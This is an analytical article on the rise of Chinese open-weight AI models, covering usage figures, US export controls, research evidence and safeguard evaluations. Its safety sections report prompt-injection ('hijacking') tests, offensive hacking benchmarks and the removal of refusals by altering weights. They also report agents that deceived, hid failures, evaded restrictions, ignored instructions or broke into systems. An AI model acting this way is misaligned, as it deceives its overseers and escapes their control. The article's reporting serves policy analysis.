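All these figures assume that the user can run the best open model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips, which are expensive and subject to export controls. Users can instead rent access from a hosting company, but they then depend on that company. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year or less. A clinic with one such card may therefore be up to twelve months behind. In the example where value doubles every year, a clinic twelve months behind would lose half the value.

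### How widely people use Chinese models

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage "among the top models" in 2026. The later figure covers only those top models, though people often quote it as a share of all OpenRouter traffic. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not say how many models count as top models. If the top models carried 60% of all traffic, for example, the Chinese models among them would account for about 37% of the total, and less popular Chinese models would add to that share.

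A true share of 61% would be surprisingly high. Anthropic alone had about 18% of all OpenRouter traffic in late June, so OpenAI, Google and every other developer would have had to share the remaining 21%.

A share of tokens also overstates the share of spending when the popular models are cheap. If Chinese models handled 61% of tokens at a tenth of their rivals' price, they would earn about 14% of the money. OpenRouter's customers are also more likely to switch models, since they signed up for a service that makes switching easy. Its data leave out people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run downloaded models, so it is unclear whether the data overstate or understate Chinese models' share of overall use.

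Evidence on which models developers build on is mixed. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, used a public leaderboard to count the models that other people had adapted from official releases. A small model from Alibaba's Qwen family had 207 adaptations, against 55 for a similar one from Meta's Llama family. Between two larger models, Llama led by 287 to 33. The leaderboard data end in March 2025, before most of the recent growth.

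Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates, but that US patents hardly mention them. They suspect that American companies use the models without disclosing it. Publication delays could also explain part of the gap, because the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing.

Most of the evidence about adopting countries comes from individual projects. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model, the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think and a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government all build on Qwen. These projects show that governments are willing to rely on Chinese weights, but not how many people use the resulting models.

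### Did American restrictions cause the rise?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that restrictions helped Chinese models because foreign customers learned they could suddenly lose access to American AI, and because Chinese developers who were short of chips had to build cheaper, more open systems.

The timing does not fit the first explanation. Before the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, people in most adopting countries could use American models online, and companies blocked access in only a few countries. Graylin and Rosenwasser reported the 61% figure on 1 July, so Chinese models must have gained most of their share before any such order. Z.ai must also have begun training GLM-5.2 well before June, although the article treats the model's release as a reply to the order.

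Price is a better explanation. In AISI's tests, tasks both models solved reliably cost an average of \$15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and \$6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, such tasks cost \$12.50 with Opus 4.5 and \$0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. American companies have also switched, although no rule kept them from using American models before June. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs, and that Coinbase and Shopify have used Chinese models for the same reason.

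Customers who want to run a model themselves need one with open weights, and few American models suit them. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, about 11 points below Kimi K2.6. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026.

Open models' improving quality probably contributed as well, though they did not catch up with the frontier. Epoch's estimate of their average lag rose slightly, from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. But models can become good enough for paid work without catching up. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), nobody used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

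### The GitHub evidence on chip controls

Jin and colleagues tested something close to the second explanation, that American policy pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted how often GitHub users copied, or "forked", a public project in the five weeks before and after four American policy events. These were the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip-making, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Their main graph uses a triple difference. With $\Delta$ for the change since the week before an event, it is

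$$(\Delta_{\text{China, LLM}} - \Delta_{\text{US, LLM}}) - (\Delta_{\text{China, other}} - \Delta_{\text{US, other}})$$

where LLM marks projects related to large language models. Subtracting the second bracket removes anything that raised Chinese activity on GitHub in general, such as the end of a holiday.

Across the four events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese series and by 0.012 in the American one. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks.

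However, Jin and colleagues did not know where the users were. They assigned all forks recorded up to and including hour 17 of the day to China and later forks to the United States. GitHub normally records times in UTC. In UTC, the hours assigned to China include almost the whole working day in India, Europe and Africa, as well as the morning in New York. Part of the rise may therefore have come from developers in adopting countries, who had other reasons to try open models.

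New model releases are another problem for the estimate. DeepSeek published V3 in late December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's US controls, and the Chinese company 01.AI published Yi-34B about two weeks after the October 2023 controls. Both releases would have attracted forks to language-model projects even without the controls, and the triple difference does not remove an effect limited to such projects.

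Jin and colleagues also report that after October 2022, Chinese researchers turned towards methods that save computing power. They measure this by the gap between the numbers of Chinese and American contributions to papers on each method. That gap can grow even if neither country changes its priorities. If all AI research doubled in both countries, Chinese contributions on a method might rise from 100 to 200 and American ones from 80 to 160, which would double the gap from 20 to 40.

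They describe their results as an association, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. China's 2021 five-year plan already promoted open-source software, so some of the shift would probably have happened without the chip controls. The controls may still have strengthened it, because when a developer publishes its weights, others can run the model on their own chips.

### Comparing safeguards

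CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of American models as customers normally get them. It ran the Chinese model on its own servers, as a local user might, and tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing an attack on known software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI graded those answers for detail, not correctness.

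CAISI also tested for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI assistant carries them out. This risk affects ordinary users. None of the 31 publicly known attacks worked against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open models but not as long as the American closed ones. A company that switched from an American model might therefore face a somewhat higher risk of hijacking, but a much lower risk than if it had chosen a weaker open model.

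Kimi K3 is better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards also let it attempt hacking. In the joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target in none of the 41 tasks, whereas the most capable models did so in about 20. It completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

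Irregular likewise reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks. In separate tests, the model reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to, which matters to any business that relies on an AI agent to follow rules. According to The Straits Times, Reuters found at least 20 studies describing deception, hidden failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. None of these agents is known to have escaped its operators' control, unlike the agents in recent incidents at American companies.

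### What changes when a model runs locally

Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests understate the risk of misuse, because anyone with the weights can alter the model until it stops refusing. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 and found that the altered version could still do most of its normal work. A developer that releases a model's weights also cannot monitor users or withdraw their copies.

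Some of the same facts are advantages for a lawful user. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers, and its model will behave the same next year, whatever a foreign company or government decides. But the hospital also has to do without the developer's help, so if researchers find a weakness in the model, the hospital's staff must install a corrected version themselves.

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The article also quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who objects that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Defenders may have little time to respond, since Epoch AI used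 GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about \$1,000 each.

### The evaluators' interests

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs American export controls and promotes American AI abroad. Evidence that Chinese models are weak or unsafe could help American sales, while evidence that they are strong could justify tighter controls, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an obvious interest in warnings about open weights. Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 were more flattering than CAISI's results.

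Political interests can also affect which results reach the public. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do.

Some details make CAISI's evaluation more credible. It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests to check that it was running GLM-5.2 properly, and it reported the model's good results against hijacking. AISI's result on short hacking tasks also agrees with CAISI's estimate. But Britain is a close American ally, so an evaluation by an institute in India or Brazil would be a more independent check. It could also test local languages, which none of these comparisons did.

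### If China restricts its own models

Chinese substitutes may not stay available. In July 2026 Business Standard relayed reports that China's commerce ministry had met technology companies to discuss limiting, and possibly banning, exports of their best models. Officials also wanted to control who could invest in AI start-ups. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, predicted that such limits would reduce China's influence abroad.

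Public statements and new releases suggested that Chinese models would remain open. President Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, as Jin and colleagues note, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August after a two-week delay for safety tests. But in October the government proposed its draft licensing rules for AI exports.

The draft's threshold for computing power would have missed several leading open models. Epoch AI estimates that training took about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ for Kimi K2.5, both less than a tenth of the draft's $10^{26}$. The separate trigger for models in the global top ten could matter much more, because it would apply to the best substitutes for American models.

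Adopting countries could keep the copies they already have, but those copies would fall further behind. If China stopped releases when the lag was four months, and no other developer released comparable open models, the lag would be sixteen months a year later. If the value of models doubles every year, the loss from being cut off from American models would rise from 21% to about 60%. Weaker Chinese models below the thresholds, or new open models from American and European developers, would reduce that loss.
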